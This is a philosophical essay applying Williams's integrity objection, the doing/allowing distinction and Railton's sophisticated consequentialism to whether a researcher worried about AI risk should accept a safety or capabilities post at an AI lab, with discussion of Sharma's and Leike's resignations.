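So it is better to say that the responsibility is of a different kind. Pedro would have to answer for killing twenty people, and Jim for not stopping him when that would have meant killing one person himself. Using the rope doesn't require you to do anything like that, so the pushed stranger has as good a claim on you as the other. Marshall (2025), a master's thesis at McMaster University, supports this reading by interpreting Williams as describing how people with commitments deliberate.

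But a different kind of responsibility can still be heavy, and Williams gives no method for weighing it. He says that anyone discussing Jim's case properly would have to ask why the distinction between projects has less force, or a different force, in that case than in George's.

George might also use the appeal to projects to defend accepting the job. If he joins the laboratory to slow it down, he could say that his project is still to oppose chemical weapons, just as Jim would shoot without wanting anyone dead. The comparison is weak because Jim would act only once, while George would spend years on experiments meant to make the weapons work. It is hard to see how he could do that competently without making their success one of his aims.

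### Classifying the choices

If George accepts, he does a lesser harm, and if he refuses, he allows his rival to do a greater one. By accepting, he wouldn't keep the programme going in Foot's sense, because it would continue without him, but he would start new lines of research and produce his own results. Refusing wouldn't remove a barrier, because he isn't yet blocking anyone.

If George took the job and later quit, that would be closer to removing a barrier, since he would have been keeping the rival out. Jeff McMahan counts withdrawing protection as merely allowing harm if you provided the protection yourself and it needs continued effort from you. By that test, George would only be allowing the rival's harm if he left. A researcher who dismantled a working safeguard that her colleagues had built would be doing harm.

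George might object that nobody is worse off if he accepts, since everyone the weapons might reach faces a lower risk if he takes the job. Charlotte Unruh's work gives this some support. She responds to Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, who argue that if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should do as little as possible, because anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. We can't simply set the unforeseeable benefits against this harm, because Mogensen and MacAskill deny that doing good has a matching special significance (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Unruh replies that an act needs the extra justification only if, judged in advance, it raises someone's risk of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states her condition in reverse, apparently by mistake, since the reversed condition would not answer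 the argument.

Whether George's work raises the risk depends on what we compare it with. Compared with the rival's work, it lowers the risk. But by the same comparison, Sassan doesn't raise Victor's risk either, because Baxter would have shot him. So anyone who thinks Sassan's act needs special justification can't judge George's work only against what his replacement would do. George would still be doing harm if he took the job, though the lower risk is a good reason to take it and might even justify that harm.

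A safety post is different if the work is protective. Suppose the researcher would test models for dangerous capabilities and report what she finds. She prevents some harm if she accepts, and allows whatever harm her replacement would miss if she declines. She does no harm either way, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives her no reason to decline.

Harmful side effects count against an action, even when they are unintended. A driver who runs somebody over by accident has still killed him. If the researcher's work speeds up dangerous AI, she can't treat that as something she merely allowed, even though her replacement might have done the same.

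Safety work is harder to classify when it fixes a fault that was keeping a dangerous model off the market. Fixing the fault resembles removing a barrier to harm. Foot would count that as allowing harm, while Quinn and Bennett would count it as doing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put it in between, and think people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody put the fault there to protect the public.

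In a capabilities job, she would do harm if making models more capable makes catastrophe more likely. Her uncertainty doesn't change this, just as a poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing has still killed her victim if the dose works.

| Choice | Harm the person does | Harm left to someone else | Does the distinction count against it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| George accepts | The lesser harm of his own research | None from the rival in this post | Yes |
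| George refuses | None | The rival's greater harm | No |
| She accepts a safety post | None, apart from side effects | Whatever she can't prevent | Only because of side effects |
| She declines a safety post | None | Whatever her replacement would miss | No |
| She accepts a capabilities post | Her contribution to the danger | None from the replacement in this post | Yes |
| She declines a capabilities post | None | The replacement's contribution | No |

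For most offers of capabilities work, the distinction only strengthens a conclusion the estimate already supports, since the lab's choice of her suggests that she would do more harm than the runner-up. The two views conflict when she has good evidence that the replacement would be more dangerous. A consequentialist would then tell her to accept if the harm she prevented exceeded the harm she did plus the good she gave up elsewhere. Quinn would want the harm prevented to be much greater, but he gives no ratio, and it isn't obvious that preventing 10 units of harm while doing 4 would be enough.

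## Finding out whether the job goes against your own commitments

Quinn worries about the people George's research might harm. Williams was more interested in George himself. He thought that a utilitarian who tells George to accept the job has misunderstood how a person's convictions are related to his actions, even if her estimate of the outcomes is perfect.

### The argument in steps

Williams uses the word "project" very broadly. A person's projects include wanting food and comfort for herself and her family, her tastes, her intellectual interests, the causes she supports, and general attitudes such as a hatred of cruelty. One of the causes Williams mentions is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, which is presumably George's. The argument in the fifth section of his 1973 essay runs roughly as follows:

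1. A utilitarian's general project is to bring about the best outcomes. This project would be empty if nobody had any others, because a good outcome consists partly of people succeeding in what they care about.
2. Some of these other projects are commitments. A person identifies with them so closely that they partly make up what her life is about.
3. When a utilitarian decides what to do, she has to treat her own commitments as one set of satisfactions among everybody's, and give them up whenever the total comes out higher without them.
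4. The total depends on what other people want and what they are going to do. So other people's projects, including harmful ones, settle what she must do.
5. But a committed person's actions come from her commitments. If she has to step aside from them whenever the total requires it, her actions no longer come from her own convictions, and she is alienated from them.

Williams calls this an attack on the person's integrity in the most literal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him connects that sense with the Latin root of "integrity", which means whole or untouched.

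Williams begins with the need for other projects because it stops the utilitarian from dismissing George's opposition. If she leaves his opposition out of the total because it is a wish about other people's welfare, which the total already includes, she must also leave out nearly every other wish that isn't selfish. Williams thinks this would give her an absurdly shallow account of what people want.

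A commitment is more than a strong desire. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, points out that hunger can be overwhelming without defining anyone's character. Someone who likes a tune may go to the opera to hear it, but an opera-lover studies the form, follows new productions and argues for its value. Philosophers call the deepest commitments ground projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* quotes Williams as saying that without something of this kind "it is unclear why I should go on at all". Williams allows that a commitment may be what only one part of a life is about, so it needn't last a lifetime.

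Williams accepts weighing our ordinary projects against other people's. If I have a ticket for the opera and you need a lift to hospital, I should treat my evening as one satisfaction among others. He objects only when the utilitarian treats commitments the same way.

On the illustrative figures, the utilitarian tells George to accept the job if his rival is much keener than he is, and to refuse it if the rival is no keener. George is the same in both cases, so whether he is told to make a career of weapons research or to keep away from it depends on the temperament of a man he may never have met.

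Letting other people's behaviour decide what you do isn't alienating in itself. Arsonists decide where a firefighter spends the night, but this doesn't alienate her, because she is committed to putting out fires. The arsonists affect only how she carries out that commitment. George, however, would be acting against his own commitment if he took the job because a more zealous rival would otherwise take it.

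Venkatesh gives the argument a more exact form, as a claim about psychology. If you are committed to a project, you can't regard it impartially, as mattering no more than a stranger's, and you can't regard it as dispensable. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism must regard all her projects in both these ways. So anyone who accepts utilitarianism can't have commitments. (Peter Railton denies this, arguing that a consequentialist can live by her commitments without calculating before each act.)

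George's opposition to weapons research can be indispensable to him even though he can imagine taking the job. If Satan threatened humanity with endless suffering unless he took it, refusing would make him a dangerous fanatic. But in ordinary life, his opposition helps determine what his options are, and he doesn't treat weapons research as one of them. The older chemist asks him to treat the opposition itself as open to debate, as a utilitarian always would.

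Venkatesh also notes that someone could adopt the utilitarian aim as her own project. Her calculations would then express her convictions rather than override them, and Williams's argument would have little force against her. The encyclopedia's entry on Williams replies that if everybody had only this project, we would be more like a swarm of bees than separate people. That seems exaggerated, since people who share an aim can still disagree about how to pursue it. But there can't be many people who have made the utilitarian aim their own, and George isn't one of them.

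None of this proves that George should refuse. Williams says these considerations don't solve the dilemmas by themselves. He wants George to begin by trying to understand his own reaction, instead of discounting it or just adding it to the total, and someone could do that and still take the job. Williams also judges that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George, but the five steps don't establish that.

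### Why George's unhappiness is beside the point

A utilitarian would reply that if opposing chemical weapons is so central to George's life, acting against it will make him miserable, and she can count that misery in the total. Williams had already argued that she should ignore distress she thinks rests on a mistake, but he also has a more basic objection. Once George is willing to treat his opposition as a source of satisfaction that can be traded against others, he has stopped treating it as a conviction. In a serious case, George will then almost always lose the argument, because one man's feelings rarely outweigh everything else.

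If the laboratory offered George therapy that would leave him perfectly content with the work, he would probably be appalled, because the weapons would be just as bad and he would no longer mind. If his objection were that the work would make him miserable, he should be grateful for the offer.

Venkatesh gives the utilitarian a better argument. George's commitment affects what he does at every election, protest and conversation about the weapons, perhaps for decades. If it does good, the total over his lifetime may be very large, and taking the job could destroy it. George could in principle work on the weapons and still oppose them, but Venkatesh thinks the job would probably weaken his opposition. Before he accepts, George can foresee that he would hear more arguments for the weapons, be unable to campaign against them, and depend on them for his income.

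This reply may well show that utilitarians should tell George to take the job in fewer cases than Williams supposed. But George would still be keeping his conviction only as long as keeping it did more good than giving it up, and Williams objected to having to hold a conviction on that condition.

### Squeamishness and self-indulgence

People who lose patience with George or Jim may accuse them of caring more about keeping their hands clean than about who gets hurt. Williams answered this charge twice.

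Williams's answer in 1973 was mainly about Jim. Jim's horror at shooting somebody seems trivial beside nineteen lives, so giving in to it looks self-indulgent. Williams replies that the horror expresses Jim's belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and that Jim doesn't experience it as just an unpleasant feeling, like seasickness. A critic can ask whether that belief is correct, or whether Jim holds it seriously, but calling him squeamish doesn't answer either question. If Jim already sees his feelings as a utilitarian does, he knows they hardly count, so the accusation adds nothing.

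Williams took up the charge of self-indulgence again in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976), after the philosopher Jonathan Glover had discussed people with a "possessive attitude" to their own virtue. Williams treats self-indulgence as a matter of motive. A generous man thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent man thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. As Williams puts it, a man may act out of his great love for Isolde or out of concern for his image as a great Tristan.

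On this account, choosing the worse outcome on moral grounds is not enough to make someone self-indulgent. A man who gets himself killed bravely doing what he thinks is his duty may be foolish, but he isn't indulging himself. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent, though. Williams imagines one who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons somebody who depends on him. If he doesn't seem to care much about any of the people he is supposed to be helping, we may suspect that he mostly cares about being a good utilitarian.

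Williams thinks integrity is admirable but is neither a virtue nor a motive. People act with integrity when they act from whatever matters most deeply to them, and they needn't think about integrity while they do it. Webber (2023) explains why. A disposition to act on your deepest commitments as such would mean valuing them just because they were yours, which Williams thought objectionably self-indulgent.

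Someone who refuses to take part in an evil may say that others will bring it about, but "not through me". Williams says these words don't express any particular motive, though they sound like a thought about oneself and Glover's critics of clean hands would attack them for that. The speaker may be afraid of being tainted, too proud to let other people's threats push him into anything, or simply opposed to what the act would do, so we have to find out which it is.

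Williams argues convincingly that the charge doesn't automatically apply to anyone who refuses. But he doesn't clear George of it, and he says it isn't easy to tell which motive is behind a refusal, whether someone else's or one's own.

### Whether the commitment has to be a good one

Williams's examples of commitments include one's own genius and the pursuit of danger, so he doesn't require commitments to be moral. If the rival chemist has built his life around making better weapons, a utilitarian who tells him to stop would alienate him from his actions, just as she would alienate George by telling him to take the job. An engineer who lives to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible could make the same complaint about anyone who asked her to slow down.

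The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Integrity* raises a problem for any account of integrity that looks only at how firmly people hold to their commitments. Its example is a used-car salesman who is wholeheartedly dedicated to getting the highest price and will lie to get it. Few people would call him a man of integrity. It also seems odd to credit someone with integrity for being true to a false picture of who she is. *Integrity and Fragmentation* argues against Williams that authentic commitment isn't enough for a good life, and that we have to bring our projects into line with values we didn't create.

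Williams has a partial defence. The encyclopedia's entry on him warns against reading the argument as praise for a virtue called integrity. He is describing what it is for an action to be somebody's own, and wicked actions can be somebody's own too. But if the argument establishes only that, it can't show that George is right to refuse.

A chemist might have built his life around opposing vaccines. His family needs money, and a vaccine laboratory offers him a job that will otherwise go to someone less able. A utilitarian would tell him to accept, which conflicts with his commitment just as the same advice conflicts with George's. Yet hardly anyone would say that he should obviously refuse. He may still have some reason to, since he believes the work poisons people. But much of our sympathy for George seems to come from agreeing with him about chemical weapons. The researcher therefore has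 to ask both whether she has a deep commitment and whether the fears behind it are justified.

In *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, Ashford (2000) uses Williams's appeal to integrity against him. She argues that, in the world as it is, any kind of integrity worth having commits us to extremely demanding moral obligations, even on Williams's own view of what those obligations are. Most people's deepest commitments include being decent, and someone who ignores others in desperate need may be less decent than she thinks. According to Venkatesh, Ashford adds that any plausible moral theory requires us to set our commitments aside in emergencies, and that extremes of wealth and poverty make emergencies common.

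Ashford thinks nobody can at present resolve the conflict between moral obligations and personal projects, and she sees it as a strength of utilitarianism that it makes the conflict explicit. If she is right, George might have to take the job and also lose something important by taking it.

*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* resists one argument for such a demanding morality, which relies on an analogy between rescuing a particular person in immediate danger and helping humanity in general. Venkatesh is sympathetic to Ashford but thinks Williams's objection goes further, because a utilitarian must always regard her commitments as dispensable, not only in emergencies.

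If the researcher believes that catastrophic risk is real, Ashford's argument makes it hard for her to cite integrity as a reason for ignoring it. But it doesn't follow that she should join a lab, because she may be able to do as much about the risk at a government institute.

### Why Jim's case is different

Jim presumably hates killing at least as much as George hates chemical weapons, yet Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot. If Jim hates killing mainly because he cares about the people who die, then shooting one captive to save nineteen serves the concern behind his commitment. But George presumably hates chemical weapons because of what they do to people, so the same reasoning would favor his taking the job.

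Unlike George, who can go home and think, Jim also has the captives in front of him. Williams suspects that their presence may simply affect Jim, and that it might not even be decent for him to stop and reason systematically about the value of life.

This plausibly describes how people decide, but it is a weak reason for caring less about people who are far away or not yet born. Williams's own essay on self-indulgence mentions a man who acts to prevent a radiation hazard to future people, and presents him as someone with a real concern for others. The point also applies only partly to AI. The deaths the researcher fears are hypothetical, but if she expects a catastrophe within a few years, nearly all the people it would kill are alive now, and some are her friends.

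A better explanation may be that George can make things worse by accepting the job, whereas Jim can't by shooting. Williams notes that if Jim shoots and the captain then breaks his word and kills everyone else, the outcome is the same as if Jim had refused. Judged by outcomes, then, Jim has reason to shoot if there is any chance that the captain will keep his promise. George's reason to accept depends on the older chemist being right about the rival. If the rival is no keener than George, or wouldn't have taken the job, accepting makes things worse, apart from what George's family gains. The lab offer carries the same risk, since the researcher could give up good work elsewhere to keep out a replacement who would have done no harm.

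The two men would also be taking on different things. Venkatesh suggests that if Jim shoots, the killing still serves the captain's project, not his own, which makes Jim less responsible for it. Years of weapons research would be George's own project, and his wife would have to live with it too. Williams says she has some reason to care about George's integrity, whereas the captives rightly have no interest in Jim's.

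### What the researcher is committed to

Williams never says exactly what George is committed to. If he is committed to abolishing chemical warfare, he might help by slowing the laboratory down from inside, and he should at least consider whether he could. Williams's verdict makes much more sense if George is committed to having no part in such work, because the rival's zeal is then irrelevant to his commitment.

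A researcher who is committed to not building dangerous AI is in George's position when a lab offers her a capabilities post. Her friend tells her that the next candidate worries less than she does. That may be true, but her commitment doesn't require her to make sure that the least dangerous person builds it. A safety post is less clear, because she might be happy to test models for dangerous capabilities but unwilling to make them obedient enough to sell. She will have to work out which of these tasks she counts as building dangerous AI.

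Another researcher may be committed to reducing the risk from AI, whoever does the work and wherever they do it. She cares what her replacement would do because it affects that risk. If she honestly concludes that the risk will be lower with her in the job, integrity is a reason to accept, and refusing in order to keep her distance from the lab would go against her own convictions. Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic are similar, since he put what he could contribute ahead of his verdict on the company. She could still be in George's position if someone told her to leave AI because malaria research would do slightly more good.

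People often describe both commitments in the same words, such as "I care about AI safety". One way to tell them apart is to ask how she would react if she learned that the other candidate was reckless and would do ten times as much harm as she would. If she would then want the job, she is probably committed to reducing risk. If she would be horrified but find the job just as impossible to take as before, she is more like George.

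She can also imagine that someone better at the work wants the safety job. If she is committed to reducing risk, she should be glad to let him have it, apart from some ordinary disappointment. If she badly wants to be the one who saves people, she may care more about her self-image than about the risk. The same test works for a refusal. Someone who objects to building dangerous AI can explain what is wrong with building it, but someone protecting her self-image will keep coming back to what kind of person she would be if she built it.

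Money is a useful test of either commitment. Williams later wrote about moral incapacity, the sense in which a decent person "could not" do certain things. Venkatesh applies the idea to George, who might sign the contract if someone held a gun to his wife's head but wouldn't sign it for a higher salary. If a bigger offer would change the researcher's mind, her objection probably isn't a commitment. Her past is also evidence, because a conviction she has built her life around should already have affected what she worked on, turned down and argued about with friends. She should be suspicious of one that first appeared with the job offer.

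Many researchers will find that they have both commitments and that the job offer makes the two conflict. Integrity can't settle the choice then, because a researcher would be acting on a deep commitment either way. The encyclopedia's *Integrity* describes the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's argument that resolving every inner conflict can undermine integrity. The researcher can take or refuse the job and still admit that the commitment she acted against was serious.

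### Sharma's resignation letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left the company on 9 February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints his letter to colleagues explaining why. He had joined two years earlier to contribute to AI safety, and had worked on AI models' tendency to flatter their users and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted to there, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He now wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity". He hoped to write, and perhaps to take a degree in poetry.

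Sharma's reasons aren't much like George's. He doesn't call his work wrong, he praises the company's kindness and its willingness to make difficult decisions, and he feels lucky to have worked on its defences. He also doesn't argue that he could reduce the risk from AI more effectively elsewhere. He seems to have found that the job no longer expressed what mattered most to him, which fits Williams's remark that a commitment may belong to only one part of a life. He doesn't say who would replace him or whether that person would do the work as well, which a consequentialist would want to know. The omission probably wouldn't surprise Williams, since Sharma was explaining what his own convictions had led him to do.

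Sharma speaks of integrity as something he wants, which Williams thought a person of integrity has no need to do. A critic could call this self-indulgent, especially as he writes in his letter that the world is in peril and he is leaving a job that dealt with part of the danger. But Williams also held that a self-conscious way of speaking doesn't reveal a suspect motive. Sharma mentions concerns that have nothing to do with his self-image, such as whether human wisdom will keep up with human power, and his final project at Anthropic was about how AI assistants could distort our humanity. He also gave up a senior post, which is some evidence of sincerity, though Williams points out that people can make sacrifices while admiring their own virtue.

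Outsiders can learn more about a lab from a specific complaint than from a letter like this. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A researcher with an offer from OpenAI could have asked its staff whether this was true. She can't check in the same way whether Sharma's work was consistent with his integrity, and even if she could, her own commitments might differ from his.

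In February 2026, the month Sharma left, Dylan Scandinaro announced that he was giving up safety research at Anthropic to become head of preparedness at OpenAI. In the announcement, which Hawley quotes, he warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do and little time to do it. He saw the danger as a reason to take a job at a frontier lab. If reducing that danger is what his life is about, Williams's argument gives him no reason to refuse, although he could still be wrong about how much he can do there.

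## How a consequentialist can keep commitments of her own

Williams's argument relies on the claim that a utilitarian must treat her own commitments as one set of satisfactions among everyone's whenever she decides what to do. Peter Railton denied this in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He agrees that someone who looked at her whole life from an impartial distance would lose a great deal, but he thinks consequentialism doesn't require her to do so. If he is right, George could refuse to work on weapons because he hates them, without first adding up everyone's satisfactions, and still be a consequentialist.

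### John and Juan

Railton describes a husband, John, who takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. He adds that he is fond of her, so helping her is no great burden. Anne might well be hurt to hear this. She would hope that he looks after her for her own sake, but he talks as if she were simply the person he can help most efficiently.

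Non-consequentialists can sound like this too. Railton's other example is Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen answers that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that they had agreed to stick together. Helen talks about duties and reciprocity rather than good results, but Lisa may find her just as chilling.

Juan is also a model husband. When a friend asks why he does so much for his wife, Linda, he says he loves her, and even likes her, so doing things for her means a lot to him. The friend asks about the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who needed help most. He thinks people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out, but he admits he can't always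 put his family first.

Both men can defend their marriages on moral grounds, but Juan acts for Linda's sake and gives the moral defence only when somebody asks for it. Railton says that Juan doesn't ordinarily act in order to do what is right, but that his motives meet a counterfactual condition: he would try to live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible.

### The paradox of hedonism

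Railton uses an old puzzle to explain how a person can have such motives. A hedonist wants to be as happy as possible and treats everything else as a means. He notices that some people who care less about their own happiness are happier than he is, because they are devoted to friends and causes for their own sake. So it seems that, given his own aim, he ought not to be a hedonist.

Railton thinks this is only a practical problem, and compares the hedonist to a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays below his best. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He works at this, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and plays better. He would have given up this approach if it hadn't improved his game, but his love of tennis is still real. He needn't hide from himself that he also wants to win.

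The hedonist can treat friendship in the same way. He has to become a loyal friend rather than seem like one, because the happy people he has noticed really are loyal. If he found that his friendships were getting worse or that he was less happy, he would reconsider.

Railton then makes the same distinction for morality. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever you face a choice, you should work out which act would do the most good and try to do it. Objective consequentialism is only the view that an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of the acts available to you. (Railton uses actual outcomes, but says expected outcomes would serve his argument about as well.) A sophisticated consequentialist wants to lead the life with the best outcomes and will use whatever way of thinking achieves that, which often isn't calculation.

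Railton argues that you can care about something for its own sake even if you would give it up under some condition. Otherwise nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since at most one of those commitments can take priority when they conflict. To care about something for its own sake is to have reasons that come directly from it, and other reasons may still outweigh them. Williams asked how anyone could come to regard a project he had built his life around as dispensable. Railton would answer that "contingency is not expendability". A couple who would separate if they made each other miserable can still be devoted to each other, and they won't reconsider every week whether to stay together.

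### When calculating makes things worse

Some emergencies leave no time for calculation, and some choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to justify it. Calculation also risks an infinite regress, since you would have to decide how long to spend deciding, and then how long to spend on that decision. In other cases, deliberating makes the outcome worse. A timid employee who stops to consider whether to ask for a raise will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentration may lose hers.

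A sophisticated consequentialist therefore cultivates dispositions, such as helping promptly in an emergency. She accepts that she will sometimes rush in and make things worse, because nobody can train herself to be prompt exactly when promptness is best, and she would do worse overall if she always stopped to think.

Railton goes further and defends dispositions that lead people to knowingly do less good than they could. Suppose Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip. He knows that he would have done more good by sending the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, his own guilt and any harm to the marriage. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly on this occasion. But Juan would have stayed at home only if he were less devoted to Linda, and he might then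 become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life. So Juan should have a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly.

Railton could have avoided this odd conclusion by adopting Robert Adams's suggestion that we have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would require. Juan's trip might then be right. But Railton thinks such a conscience will occasionally require an act with worse results than an alternative, and he won't call that act right.

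The philosopher R. M. Hare also separated everyday thinking from the utilitarian standard. On his view, as Williams describes it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), we mostly think at an "intuitive" level, using simple principles that we learned as children and would break only with great repugnance. At the "critical" level, we reason as utilitarians and can ask which everyday principles are useful. Hare thinks that if we tried to calculate in everyday situations, we would probably get the answer wrong, especially by favouring ourselves.

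*The Alienation Objection*, an article in an online guide to utilitarianism, contrasts this sort of two-level view with Railton's. On a two-level view, a person may change her strategy without changing what she ultimately wants. The sophisticated consequentialist also acquires new wants, such as Juan's desire for Linda to be happy for her own sake. The contrast is probably less sharp for Hare, since the principles he has in mind shape people's feelings as well as their decisions.

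Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should believe some other theory. Consequentialism could in principle be self-effacing. Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people fail to follow Immanuel Kant's duty-based morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton doesn't think this would refute consequentialism, because whether a theory is true doesn't depend on whether believing it does good.

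### Whether anything is left of the theory

Williams had anticipated replies of this kind in his 1973 essay in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. Smart had also separated what makes an act right from what should motivate people, and Williams argued that a direct utilitarian like Smart, who judges each act by its own consequences, can't do this. Direct utilitarians disagree with other utilitarians about which acts are right. A utilitarian sees little use in brooding over the past, so for her that question matters mainly when somebody is deciding what to do. The direct utilitarian's theory therefore has to be about what people should ask themselves when they decide, and she can't then encourage them to ask something else.

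Railton has a good answer to this, which is that people decide what sort of person to become as well as what to do on a particular occasion. Juan's consequentialism can affect how he lives and what he would change about his life even if he never thinks about it on the way to see Linda.

Williams also has a reason for expecting utilitarians to give up more and more of their way of thinking. Suppose a utilitarian faces an opponent who isn't cooperative. She must always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome, which often means acting first. Her opponent knows this and raises the stakes, so she raises them again. Each step makes sense to her, and the result is a disaster. Williams thinks people can limit such conflicts only if they have a firm disposition to do less than utilitarianism would require, even when holding back may cost a lot. (An AI company that speeds up because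 a less careful rival might get there first seems open to the same danger.)

This is itself a utilitarian argument for not thinking like a utilitarian, as Williams admits. He concludes that the theory's fate is "to usher itself from the scene". If it requires only that people think in whatever way is best, he says, it should no longer be called utilitarianism. He leaves open whether this makes the theory unacceptable or only means that nobody ought to accept it.

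Railton thinks Williams exaggerates how much of our thinking would have to change, and he would keep consequentialism as a standard even if all of it had to. That seems logically right, but the standard can help a researcher decide on a job offer only if she can sometimes consult it, as Juan does.

### Government House

If people shouldn't think as utilitarians most of the time, somebody presumably has to work out which other ways of thinking are useful. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that only a small group might do this. He thought an enlightened few could live by complicated rules with exceptions that would do harm if everyone tried to use them. He concluded that it might be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that the few should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

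Williams named this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. He had made the same comparison in 1973, when he argued that a utilitarian government ruling a non-utilitarian public would be manipulative and would probably need coercion to survive.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) defends Sidgwick and accepts that consequentialism does imply secret exceptions. It holds that accepting them helps to explain why we should believe the theory even while we disapprove of some of its implications. Railton denies that a true moral theory must always be one we could openly teach. Teaching a theory is an action, he says, and a consequentialist has no reason to exempt it from being judged by its results. He adds that no way of making decisions, once widespread, can guarantee that people won't abuse one another.

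The political charge has little force against a researcher thinking about her own life, because she isn't deceiving anybody. It would apply to a lab's leaders if they taught their staff firm rules about safety while privately working out exceptions for themselves. But Williams thinks a similar problem can arise within one person's mind. When Hare's thinker reflects on her principles in a calm moment, she sees her loyalty to her friends as a device for producing good results, and then she goes back to being loyal. Williams doubts that anyone can switch between these views on a timetable. She would need a kind of "willed forgetting" to stop her reflections from unnerving her under pressure.

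Railton's tennis player seems to show that a consequentialist can keep her commitments without forgetting her consequentialism, though his desire to win and his love of the game rarely conflict during a match. The older chemist, however, is arguing that George's conviction will make things worse on this occasion. If George keeps it only because it is usually for the best, then he has to avoid thinking about whether it is for the best just when someone has given him reason to doubt it.

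### Divided motives

Michael Stocker had a different worry, that a person's motives would not match her reasons. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, holds that we should value what motivates us and be motivated by what we value. He thinks modern ethical theories make this harmony impossible, and leave us either divided or without much of what makes life valuable. *The Alienation Objection* adapts one of his examples. You visit a friend in hospital, and when he thanks you, you tell him you had calculated that you could do the most good there because the soup kitchen already had enough staff. A sophisticated consequentialist would visit because she cared about him, but she would still believe the visit was right because it did the most good. According to Stocker, her motive would then differ from the reason she thinks justifies the visit.

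*The Alienation Objection* sets out Richard Yetter Chappell's view that utilitarians can avoid this division. Overall well-being matters only because each person matters, so "the general good" is shorthand for many separate concerns for particular people. Your reason for visiting your friend, that it will cheer him up, is already one that utilitarianism recognises. If you could do more good elsewhere, you would have stronger reasons to help the people there, but those reasons would also be about particular people.

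This works well for friends and less well for hobbies, which are probably valuable only for the happiness or company they bring. According to the article, we can accept that about hobbies without much loss, and stop dwelling on it if it spoils our fun.

George's opposition to weapons falls in between. If he opposes them because of the people they burn and choke, Chappell's reply applies to him directly, and he needn't think about totals. But the people his rival's work would injure matter in the same way, so acting on his own concern now means taking the job. If he is instead committed to having no part in such work, Chappell's reply doesn't cover his commitment, because staying out of a laboratory isn't part of anybody's well-being. Either way, the reply gives George no reason to refuse the job, though it makes his reasons less impersonal.

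### What the commitment depends on

Railton moves consequentialism out of Juan's motives and into a background condition on his marriage. Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley think the problem lies in that condition rather than his motives. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995), they argue that such conditions help distinguish one kind of relationship from another. A man who would leave his friends whenever he could do more good without them therefore has a different kind of relationship with them than an ordinary friend does, even if he never thinks about the condition.

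Barry Maguire and Calvin Baker also doubt that a background condition is enough. If your partner told you that she was with you only because it was best for the world, you might reasonably start to question the relationship, however warmly she had behaved until then. They consider a consequentialist who responds by no longer asking whether this friendship is for the best, only whether it's for the best that she is someone who forms close friendships. Maguire and Baker think this might well avoid alienation, but that she would then live nearly all of her life by principles that aren't consequentialist. They think it's mostly a question of words whether to keep calling her view consequentialism.

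Railton answers that every commitment depends on some condition, and that a critic has to show why *this* condition would ruin the relationship. Moral conditions are often harmless. Linda probably wouldn't mind that Juan would leave her if she became a murderer, and she might think less of him if he wouldn't.

But Railton uses two different conditions. He says that Juan would change his life if he thought it was not morally *defensible*, but he defines a sophisticated consequentialist as someone committed to the life with the *best* outcomes. Most decent people accept the first condition. The second is much stricter, because a good marriage could fail it by doing slightly less good than some other life open to Juan. Much of Juan's appeal comes from the first condition, but a consequentialist is strictly entitled only to the second. She can say that people who keep testing their lives against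 the second condition do worse, which is probably true, but she would still have to change her life if she happened to learn that it failed.

How often that would happen depends on the state of the world. Railton accepts that a consequentialist is negatively responsible whenever she does less good than she could, and that this can be very demanding. When disaster strikes a country with no organised relief, people everywhere may have to drop what they are doing, but if the country has a good relief service, amateurs who rush in will mostly get in the way. He infers that a consequentialist should meet her responsibility mainly by supporting better institutions rather than by trying to save the world alone. On this view, a researcher who fears AI might do more good by helping to build a competent inspectorate than by trying to be the one careful person on a team. Later researchers would then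 have less reason to reorganise their lives around the danger.

Railton also thinks Williams's concern for existing commitments could be unfairly conservative. Women's demands for equality disrupted projects that many men had built their lives around. Giving great weight to that disruption would favour people who were comfortable with the old arrangements over people who had never had much chance to pursue their own projects.

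### Ten offers

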